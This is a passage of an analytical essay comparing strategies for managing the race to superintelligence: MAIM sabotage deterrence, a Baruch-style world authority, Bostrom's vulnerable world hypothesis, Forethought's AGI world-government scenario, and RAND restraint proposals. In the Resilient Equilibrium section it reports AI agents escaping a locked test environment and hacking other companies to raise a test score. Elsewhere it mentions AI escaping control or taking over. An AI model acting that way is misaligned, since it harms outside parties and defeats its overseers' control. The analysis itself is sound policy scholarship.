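If sabotage removes only the forbidden project, the state can return to ordinary AI work, so *L* equals *A*. Racing is then worthwhile at any *p* below 1, because the state has nothing to lose by trying. If an attack also ruins its ordinary AI work, *L* is zero. In that case, if *V* is 100 and *A* is 20, the threat deters once the chance of a successful attack exceeds 80%. If *V* is 1,000, the chance must exceed 98%. The size of the prize, which makes superintelligence so frightening to a state's rivals, also makes the state harder to deter. A state that feared losing control of its own system would put *V* lower and be easier to deter.

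Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every race, and that in practice no state would keep racing if it faced the full range of responses they describe. The first answer is sound, since sabotage that deters nobody can still delay a project. The second relies on the harshest responses, which lower *L* the most but are also the most likely to start a war, because the target can still hit back with its armed forces, including any nuclear weapons. MAIM among nuclear powers therefore depends on MAD continuing to work.

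### Measures to keep the peace

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that sabotage without agreed limits could easily escalate. They want states to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that each side knows which activities would provoke which response and does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments should formally tie the disruption of AI projects to specific national security interests and keep revising their red lines in talks among several countries. They leave room for some ambiguity. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold even though it is not exactly defined.

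*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building large data centers far from cities, as states have often done with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Some existing sites, such as Colossus 2 in Memphis, are already in cities. Putting future sites far from cities might also make a government more willing to order a strike, because fewer people would die.

A more surprising recommendation is that states avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Cold War strategists similarly worried that missile defences would alarm the other side, because a country that could shield itself could attack without fear of retaliation. Under MAIM, a fortified data center would suggest that its owner was about to bid for dominance. Frelinger and Mueller recommend the opposite, a more resilient AI industry.

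Governments would find the advice against hardening data centers difficult to follow, because a data center vulnerable to a rival's sabotage is probably vulnerable to thieves and terrorists too. A company that guarded its best model poorly could lose it to people whom the threat of sabotage would not deter. In principle, a state could protect its models from theft while leaving its buildings exposed to attack, but spies and saboteurs can often exploit the same weakness.

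Transparency is the most promising of the measures. If each side could see what the other was doing, it would have less reason to attack on a rumour. Hendrycks and Khoja mention ways to verify the location of chips, as well as AI-assisted inspections of data centers. They argue that states will not rush to accept such measures without a strong reason, and that the danger of sabotage is one. Once inspections were in place, the threat of disruption would enforce whatever limits the states had agreed on. This is a plausible route to cooperation, but it would be hard to start because the first inspectors to enter a data center would also learn how to attack it.

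### How this differs from a ban

MAIM has a more modest aim than MIRI's draft agreement. It seeks a balance of power in which no state can gain dominance through AI. Countries could keep building and selling better AI as long as their rivals did not feel mortally threatened.

The simplest version of MAIM needs no new treaty, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out. This is a real advantage over the ban, which would require both Washington and Beijing to fear superintelligence more than they fear giving up the race. MAIM relies only on the fear they already have of each other.

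The drawback is that no common rule defines when a rival has gone too far, so each state decides for itself. MIRI's draft also lets members act on their own judgment, but a council reviews their actions, and every member has accepted the limit being enforced. A state practising MAIM answers to no council and may be running a project much like the one it sabotages.

A balance of power would not necessarily make accidents less likely. Two evenly matched projects racing toward superintelligence could keep either country from dominating the other, but humanity could lose control of either one. Hendrycks and Khoja want intelligence recursion to provoke sabotage wherever it happens. But a government about to start its own recursion might prefer a quiet agreement with its rival to a crisis that exposed both projects, whereas an inspector enforcing a ban would have to object to both.

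MAIM would also be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify. By then, the inspections and agreed limits would look much like an enforced treaty. The remaining disagreements with the MIRI draft would be about where to set the limits and whether fear of sabotage or fear of extinction would better persuade governments to sign.

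### Prediction and recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will threaten or sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence, whatever scholars advise. They recommend that governments prepare for this and set rules to govern it. Readers often confuse the prediction with the recommendation.

Even the prediction varies in strength. The paper says that states "may threaten to sabotage" dangerous projects for deterrence. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online summary of the same strategy, says they "may preventively sabotage" them, which means carrying out the attack. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay for general readers, makes the milder prediction that rivals might turn to threats rather than give up power.

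The lower rungs of the ladder make the prediction believable. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, and that military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. Governments don't have to believe in superintelligence to do either. But these activities are weak evidence that a president would order missiles fired at Chinese or American soil, because leaders would first have to believe that the danger was both enormous and close. Wildeford, Delaney and another critic, David Abecassis, doubt that governments will have the foresight to act aggressively in time.

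China's behaviour so far gives some support to the doubters. Stokes finds in his CNAS report that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI researchers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. A government that doesn't expect AGI to transform the balance of power has little reason to risk a war over it. Such beliefs can change quickly, though, and *Superintelligence Strategy* could help change them by giving defence ministries reasons to fear a rival's AI projects.

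The recommendation depends heavily on the prediction that states will sabotage one another's AI projects anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, such as attacks based on poor intelligence. If the prediction is right, their complaint is justified, because agreed limits and better information can only help. But if states would otherwise have held back, a doctrine that makes sabotage normal could cause attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt" superintelligence projects, and regard such efforts as self-defence. A government that shared this view would find it easier to attack in a doubtful case.

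Even if the prediction is wrong, the recommendations to hold talks about red lines and to build data centers away from cities would still make sense as precautions against an unlikely war. Building up the means to sabotage a rival is harder to defend as a precaution, because the rival would probably notice and do the same.

### What Stokes recommended to Washington

In the United States, planning of this kind entered public debate in August 2026 with Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*. Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already here, without forecasting when it will arrive. He asks what Washington and Beijing would do while both were pursuing it, when one was on the verge of it, when one had it, and when both had it.

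The public CNAS summary lists nine recommendations, including the scenario exercise to test "when and how" to intervene against Chinese AGI. Others include better tracking of progress towards AGI, diplomatic channels with allies and with China, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The summary does not mention bombing. In it, Stokes warns that the race itself could increase the risk of military conflict.

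In the full report, Stokes goes further than in the summary and asks the government to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, including strikes before China has AGI. Wilkins quotes him as writing that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also writes that conventional munitions could destroy data centers. But he calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French technology site Developpez in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

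At an online event in early September, Stokes said that agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify action of this kind. He added that thinking through the details would help officials reason from the technology to policy, as an earlier generation had done with nuclear weapons. Wilkins printed this remark directly after a sentence about bombing from the report, as if both came from the same passage, which made a comment about planning in general read as one about how to bomb China.

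Other accounts reported a request to consider strikes as a proposal to carry them out. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor is titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), and the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha, 2026) used the same verb in a headline that called the idea utterly reckless. Headlines in which Washington is urged only to "consider" strikes represent the full report fairly, though they omit the rest of his advice.

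Stokes's request for an exercise is modest, and RAND has already run similar ones, which Predd, Chessen and Smith describe in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Participants face an invented AI crisis and work out its implications, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. Such a game might well persuade officials that a strike would be a disaster. But Stokes words the recommendation to cover when and how the United States might intervene, not whether it should, which makes that conclusion a little less likely.

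His plan also differs from MAIM in that he is advising one side on how to avoid losing, while Hendrycks and his co-authors want threats that run in both directions and leave neither side dominant. But his "laggard state" could be either country, and China is currently the more likely one because American companies lead Chinese ones by some months. Any reasoning that would justify an American strike on a Chinese data center would therefore, for now, give Beijing a better reason to strike an American one.

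## The case for a world authority with global surveillance

A government that sabotages a rival's AI project gives the rival a reason to do the same. A world authority could end the contest by removing the most dangerous work from national control. The idea is older than AI. The United States formally proposed such an authority for atomic energy within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, and by then the philosopher Bertrand Russell had suggested that a war might be worth fighting to establish one.

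### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the proposal on June 14, 1946. He took much of it from an American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Baruch Plan*, the study proposed making one international body the sole owner of atomic technology, rather than outlawing nuclear weapons.

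*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called this body the International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. It would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because inspectors who knew less than the people they inspected would miss signs of cheating.

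Giving the Authority all the dangerous work would also simplify inspection. Any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to determine whether a state was using it for peaceful purposes. The same would be true of AI if a single international body carried out all large training runs.

Baruch said that punishment was the central issue. The UN Charter let any of the five great powers veto a penalty, and he wanted to abolish the veto only for atomic violations. He argued that there would be no time for long debates, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

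The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working and the punishments were in place. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to admit inspectors and give up control of its uranium while the Americans still had their bombs.

Andrei Gromyko rejected the plan for the Soviet Union on July 24. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, stresses that the Authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States could count on a majority. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes six months of debate in which neither side gave way. The United States would not give up its bombs without adequate controls, because it saw Soviet troops as a threat to eastern Europe and its own conventional forces were rapidly shrinking.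 The Soviet Union would not give up its veto. It abstained when the commission voted on December 31, saying that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Abolishing the veto also would not have solved the hardest part of enforcement, because if a great power resisted a vote to punish it, someone would still have to fight it.

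### Russell's threat of war

Russell began an article three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, and a Glasgow newspaper published it on August 18. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) argued that an international authority should have the sole power to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium, and enough armed force to protect both. He feared that this was utopian, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would trust the other enough to agree.

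He then described a course he liked less but still preferred to the end of civilised life. While the United States alone had the bomb, it could insist on disarming every country that refused a close military alliance with it, and "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief". He expected the United States to hold back out of respect for international justice. In that case, he hoped one power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to keep the peace everywhere.

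Russell returned to the subject in more than a dozen speeches and articles by the end of 1948. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, points out that he never proposed attacking the Soviet Union outright, though critics often accuse him of wanting to. From 1945 to 1947 he publicly called for the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control, and he thought Moscow would probably give in. In a private letter of September 1945, he wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years, followed by a world empire, could save the world, but he called this "a thing which I should not dream of advocating".

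In October 1945 Bertrand Russell listed the conditions under which a world government could justly go to war with a state that refused to join. Peaceful persuasion must have failed, and the war must be winnable without exhausting the victor. The government must be democratic, and its purpose must be to make later wars less likely. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a powerful alliance should invite Russia to join and go to war if it refused. A writer in The Spectator (1947), who heard Russell make this case that month, reported that it shocked some of the liberals in the room.

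Russell became less hopeful in 1948, after a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet opposition to the Baruch Plan. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, that he did not think the Russians would yield without a war, and that a war would be worthwhile even though it would destroy western Europe's civilisation for centuries. His public case had assumed that the threat of war would probably be enough. The letter shows that he was willing to fight even after he stopped believing this, because he valued world government so highly and feared communism so much.

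At Westminster School that November, he urged the West to strengthen its alliance until the Russians could see that they would lose a war. During questions he said that if Soviet aggression continued, a war before Russia had the bomb would be better than one afterwards. Newspapers reported that he had called for an immediate attack, which he denied.

Russell's later accounts contradict each other. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". The next year Marseille published the letter. When a BBC interviewer asked in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, Russell said that it was entirely true and that he did not repent of it. He had hoped the Russians would give way, he said, but nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. In an appendix to *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) he wrote that his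 aim had always been to prevent war and that his policy had changed with the circumstances. In his autobiography he claimed to have forgotten making the proposal. Perkins doubts this, since Russell had admitted making it in print in 1951, and suspects that he wanted to distract from the harshness of the Marseille letter.

In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz denies that Russell publicly advocated preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect of the death penalty only to get a confession. This is probably fair to Russell's intentions, but threatening a war is no different from advocating one if the other side refuses, as Russell concedes in his remark about bluffs. Blitz also faults Russell for never answering the American diplomat George Kennan, who warned in 1947 that open threats could leave Moscow unable to back down without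 losing prestige.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the great war that Russell expected has not happened. Perkins concludes that Russell underestimated the chance of peaceful coexistence, at least in the Marseille letter. Perkins also agrees with a critic that Russell was factually wrong in 1945 about whether the United States could win a nuclear war. Anyone who makes the same argument about AI has to explain why coexistence would fail this time.

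### The vulnerable world hypothesis

One argument for a world authority is that the world came close to nuclear war without one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war, though he notes that other prominent scholars think the danger was always very low. He extends Russell's worry about nuclear weapons to technology in general. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Russell made an early version of this broader claim in a 1945 speech to the House of Lords.

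Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful to some degree. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In his example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. No government could keep the method secret for long or confiscate all the glass. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would be more than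 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

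- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have very varied motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable.

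| Type | How the catastrophe happens | Bostrom's example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops the act before it happens |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something that could devastate the world | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Global governance |
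| 2b | Very many people gain from small harms that add up to a disaster | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would choose to use it | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Greater caution, though this is weak protection |

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and governance

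Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively, and creating effective global governance.

Stopping technology would mean ending invention almost everywhere, which Bostrom considers an existential catastrophe in its own right. He recommends that governments slow the most dangerous research and speed up work on defences, but if attack remains easier than defence, this would only delay the danger.

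Changing people's motives would help least against Type 1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many destroyers it would take to cause a catastrophe with a given black ball. If one is enough, reducing their number from 8,000 to 4,000 would barely lower the risk. Motives matter more when the danger comes from a few states. A weapon that rewarded striking first would be much less alarming if the states that owned it trusted each other as Finland and Sweden do, but Bostrom thinks such trust would be difficult to create.

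Bostrom argues that the world needs both of the two remaining options, preventive policing and global governance. Even perfect surveillance of its own citizens would not stop a state from attacking its neighbour, and he observes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at controlling their populations. Global governance could keep the peace between states, but it could not stop a lone terrorist unless each state policed its own territory. With both, he argues, the world could survive most black balls and safely continue inventing.

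The conclusion follows partly from the definitions, since an invention that cheap vaccines or better air filters could contain would not count as a black ball. The argument therefore shows what a vulnerable world would need, but not how likely we are to live in one.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like, and says he chose the Orwellian name on purpose. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and forwards anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can speak to the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors are watching. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines check the officers for abuse. Bostrom estimates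 that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output.

He does not recommend building it. He concludes that his argument gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He names several dangers, including a world government that falls into the wrong hands and permanently prevents political progress, and offers no judgment on the overall balance. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as closer monitoring of biology laboratories.

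Bostrom treats the panopticon as a possible policy. In his summary for policymakers, he writes that a general ability to cope with Type 1 inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before the invention appears. Such a system would take many years to build, but the warning might come only days or hours ahead, so he discusses building it early and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" but says the risk might be worth accepting. He suggests that permission to run the system could be split among independent groups, though he leaves open how well such safeguards would work.

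Bostrom's argument requires police to suppress only what a very large majority strongly condemns, and the world body to handle only disputes that could end in devastation. But the world body would not have to be legitimate. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose safety on everybody else, an outcome much like the one Russell had hoped for in 1945.

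### What the argument implies for AI

Bostrom says little about AI in the paper, but he suggests in a note that a race to build superintelligence could be a case of Type 2a. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who will take greater risks, so a disaster could happen even if nobody wants one.

If he is right, the main remedy for AI is global governance, and the freedom tags are mostly irrelevant. As long as dangerous training runs need thousands of specialized chips, an authority could concentrate on chip factories, large data centers and the few thousand people with the necessary skills. Those people would find the monitoring intrusive, but everyone else would barely notice it.

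This would change if researchers learned to build a superintelligence on a small cluster. AI would then belong to Type 1, and the authority would have to watch anyone who owned a modest number of chips. MIRI's draft agreement restricts research on better training methods partly to prevent this. AI could also be Type 0, in which case the world's best engineers might cooperate fully and still wrongly conclude that a system was safe. A world authority would be little help then, and might approve the fatal training run itself.

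Advocates of compulsion argue that one uncooperative state is enough to defeat everyone else's precautions. Bostrom's example is a biological weapon that could kill billions in a single use. A state that refused to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, would endanger every other country, much as a failed state does by sheltering pirates. So would a state that let a superintelligence escape. A ban also makes cheating more rewarding, because whoever breaks it has no competitors.

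Supporters of a world authority want more than a treaty that most states would probably obey, because even a small chance of violation adds up across countries and years. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that ten countries could build a superintelligence, and that each has a 1% chance of breaking the ban in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep to it for 20 years is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If an authority could reduce each country's annual chance of breaking the ban to 0.1%, the chance that it lasts 20 years would rise to about 82%.

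They also show a limit to the claim. Only states with enough chips and expertise count, and a breach is fatal only if the cheating state finishes before the others stop it. For now, an authority that could reliably restrain the United States, China and a few others would remove most of the danger, but those are the states it would find hardest to restrain.

Bostrom doubts that governments would create such an authority in time. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons. He acknowledges one encouraging case, the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. AI is more like nuclear weapons than like those chemicals, because governments expect it to make them powerful.

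### A world government that nobody planned

A world authority is one kind of singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one top decision-maker, which he discussed in a 2006 paper. The term applies however well the decision-maker rules, so it covers an elected world parliament, a dictator, or an AI that had taken control. Any of them could end a race between states because no rival would remain, but a singleton could still make a fatal mistake on its own.

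States could also arrive at a singleton by winning the race to AGI instead of stopping it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note that the research organisation describes as work in progress, considers how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone intending it.

The argument assumes that the project can make its AI do what it wants. Whoever runs the project then decides whose instructions the AI follows, by default those of the project's own board. If an intelligence explosion follows, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project gains a decisive strategic advantage unless others quickly stop it. Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise its own army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The project would decide whether to share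 its power.

Baruch wanted his Authority to have superior knowledge as well as legal powers, whereas Forethought's project would have only the knowledge, with no legal authority over the rest of the world.

Forethought calls an intelligence explosion fairly likely but admits that nobody knows how fast, long-lasting or concentrated it would be. If progress were slow or competitors soon caught up, existing governments might handle AGI without much disruption. Of the possible AGI projects, one run by a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government could see what was happening and seize control. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment, but they would find it harder to restrain a group of governments that controlled the whole chip supply chain.

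Although such a group would be the hardest to stop, Forethought argues that the possibility of world government makes a multinational project more desirable, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies, partly because Washington would be unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%.

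The coalition's rules would be temporary, and members would be bound to renegotiate them after some years, when AI could help design something better. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that no member could take over by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Forethought holds these views weakly, and claims only that the prospect of world government strengthens the case for each feature, not that the features are best overall.

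Forethought's defence of leaving most countries out is less convincing. It reasons that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only one more. This may be a sensible way to measure the diversity of moral views in a government, but it would not reassure the billions of people the project left without a vote, or governments with nuclear weapons.

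Forethought recognises that excluded countries might steal the project's models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack it. It therefore recommends giving them large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Those countries would have to decide before the project succeeded whether to believe the assurances, because nobody could enforce them afterwards.

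## The case for restraint without force or world government

Fear of a rival's AI project can cause a war even if the project would never give its owner dominance. Several American analysts therefore look for ways to reduce this fear and limit the damage while states keep their independence and their AI industries. They accept that advanced AI is dangerous, but mostly expect dangers that countries can survive and learn from.

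### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Michael Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) proposes an alternative to MAIM that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He and two colleagues had already criticised MAIM as impractical and destabilising. Resilient Equilibrium rests on a forecast of how superintelligence will arrive.

He expects AI to advance in many small steps rather than one leap. It will become superhuman in some fields long before others, and its discoveries will take time to put to use. If so, no single advance would let one country dominate the rest, and no single moment would justify a strike. The more likely danger is a growing number of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or a system escaping its developers' control. Bombing a rival's data centers would do little about most of these.

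The strategy has four elements, and only the first, restraint and reassurance, needs Beijing's agreement. Both governments would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and could work together against dangers they both fear, such as AI-designed biological weapons. Washington could make the promise official doctrine and avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate anyone. Mazarr admits the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, but thinks later agreements could build on these promises.

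Washington could start on the other three elements on its own. It would gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI projects and learn to trace AI-enabled attacks to their source. It would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make the country resilient by dispersing and hardening data centers, greatly improving cybersecurity, and preparing essential services to keep running in a crisis. Beijing would have to tolerate American spying and a strong American AI industry, and would presumably respond with the same measures.

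Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Peace between the superpowers depended on neither being able to disarm the other with a first strike, and he wants AI rivals to have the same confidence that they could absorb an attack and retaliate. But the parts of his proposal partly conflict. A dispersed and concealed AI industry is harder to attack but also harder to monitor, so if both countries followed his advice, each would know less about the other, and inspectors would find it harder to verify any later treaty.

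Events since the essay appeared in February support part of the forecast. Mazarr thought the first serious AI incidents might come within months. In July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. The incident was serious but limited, and no foreign government was behind it.

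The speed of progress is less reassuring, because rapid progress leaves governments less time to become resilient even if it comes in small steps. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller worry that governments will race recklessly because they expect the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The anonymous *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a critical review of their RAND paper, lists five assumptions behind such a race that Frelinger and Mueller consider fragile: that the United States will get to AGI first, that it will benefit quickly, that it will keep its advantage, that its rivals will not attack in the meantime, and that American society will cope with the disruption.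 If each assumption independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third.

Their alternative, AGI Rideout, aims to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the AI race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons appeared. This would leave future leaders with as many options as possible.

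Keeping options open is sensible because nobody knows how powerful AGI will be. Bombing a data center because of a mistaken forecast may start a war, which is worse than wasting some money on preparations for an attack that never comes. The preparations could still be expensive. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* questions Frelinger and Mueller's description of the strategy as relatively cheap, since it involves duplicate infrastructure and new government agencies, and might slow AI companies down.

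According to the review, the strategy also contradicts itself about what intelligence agencies can do. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI, yet they propose an intelligence center to spot dangerous military uses of AI in time to counter them. But the two tasks differ. A new weapon usually has to be built and tested before anyone can use it, and a resilient country might survive missing one. A mistake about AGI would do far more harm if the response to AGI is a preventive war.

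A more serious objection is that if intelligence recursion gave the leader a permanent lead, a country that survived the transition would only have postponed its defeat. Resilience could also make losing control of AI more dangerous, because data centers that can keep running through an attack may be harder to shut down.

Governments have selfish reasons to become resilient even if their rivals do not. Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), compares AI competition to a marathon in which each country's progress is its accumulated gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles accidents well could therefore overtake one with better models.

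Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen defend a broader kind of restraint in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure. In their view, a Chinese lead would matter only if it became large enough to endanger the American homeland. They therefore favor less emphasis on military commitments and punitive trade measures, and more on investment at home.

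Lonergan and Jensen also favour permissive regulation of American AI companies. This would do little to reassure people who mainly fear losing control of AI, because the companies could still race one another while their government showed restraint towards other states.

### Convincing rivals that they are safe

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. International relations scholars would recognise this as a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future power.

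A promise made today is hard to believe because the advantage might be so valuable that any penalty for breaking the promise would look trivial. The people in charge might also change, or become more aggressive as domination came within reach.

Patell and Guest use simple game theory to work out what kind of promise could be credible despite these problems. Spending money to prove good intentions does not work, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount to avoid a war until it had its advantage, so a rival could learn nothing from the spending. A penalty that applies only if the state breaks its promise is more useful, but it deters an aggressive state only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Damage to America's reputation probably would not be large enough, since voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to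 punish a state that already dominated them.

The model also shows how much doubt a rival can tolerate. Let *c* be the cost to the rival of a preventive war, *V* the larger cost of being trampled, and *p* the chance that a well-meaning leader later turns aggressive. The rival stays at peace only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

If being trampled is ten times as bad as the war, the rival will tolerate up to a 10% chance of being trampled. This assumes that the war would certainly stop the leading state. If the war had only a 50% chance of doing so, the rival would tolerate up to 20%.

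Real rivals have other doubts that make them easier to reassure. They may not believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would want to use one to trample them. If a rival gave each step a 40% chance, assuming the earlier steps had happened, it would put its overall chance of being trampled at about 6%. A rival that expected to catch up would also need reassurance only until then.

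Patell and Guest consider many possible measures, including these:

| Measure | How it could reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained diplomacy | Officials keep renewing their assurances and can learn whether the rival believes them | Talk is cheap |
| Respect for sovereignty written into the rules that AI systems follow | The systems should refuse to help trample another country | Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably |
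| Limits built into AI chips | The hardware blocks the most threatening capabilities | The technology may need several years, and harmless-looking research could still lead to weapons |
| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | A president would find it harder to attack without scrutiny | The law might not cover new kinds of attack |
| Escrow | The United States keeps many of its AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them | It might take the chips back by force or no longer need them |
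| Active shields | Weapons work only in response to an attack | The weapons must be hard to deceive and make up much of the arsenal |
| Automatic penalties | A detected American first strike disables important American assets | A false alarm could trigger the penalty |

No single measure would be enough, but Patell and Guest think several of the first four together might be. They call the last three speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

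Even the ordinary measures could easily fail because of their details. A 2014 bill to strengthen Congress's role defined a significant conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack carried out by AI, which could involve no soldiers and end within a day. New rules for secret AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were nearly ready.

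A guarantee that made trampling impossible would fully reassure rivals if they could verify it. They would need to know that no American AI system would help with trampling and that no secret system existed. Engineers with access to a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so the United States would also have to show that nobody had done this. Each AI system would then have to pass the guarantee on to any successor it helped to build. Patell and Guest warn that locking in behaviour this way could make accidents more likely, because engineers may need to change the goals of a faulty system.

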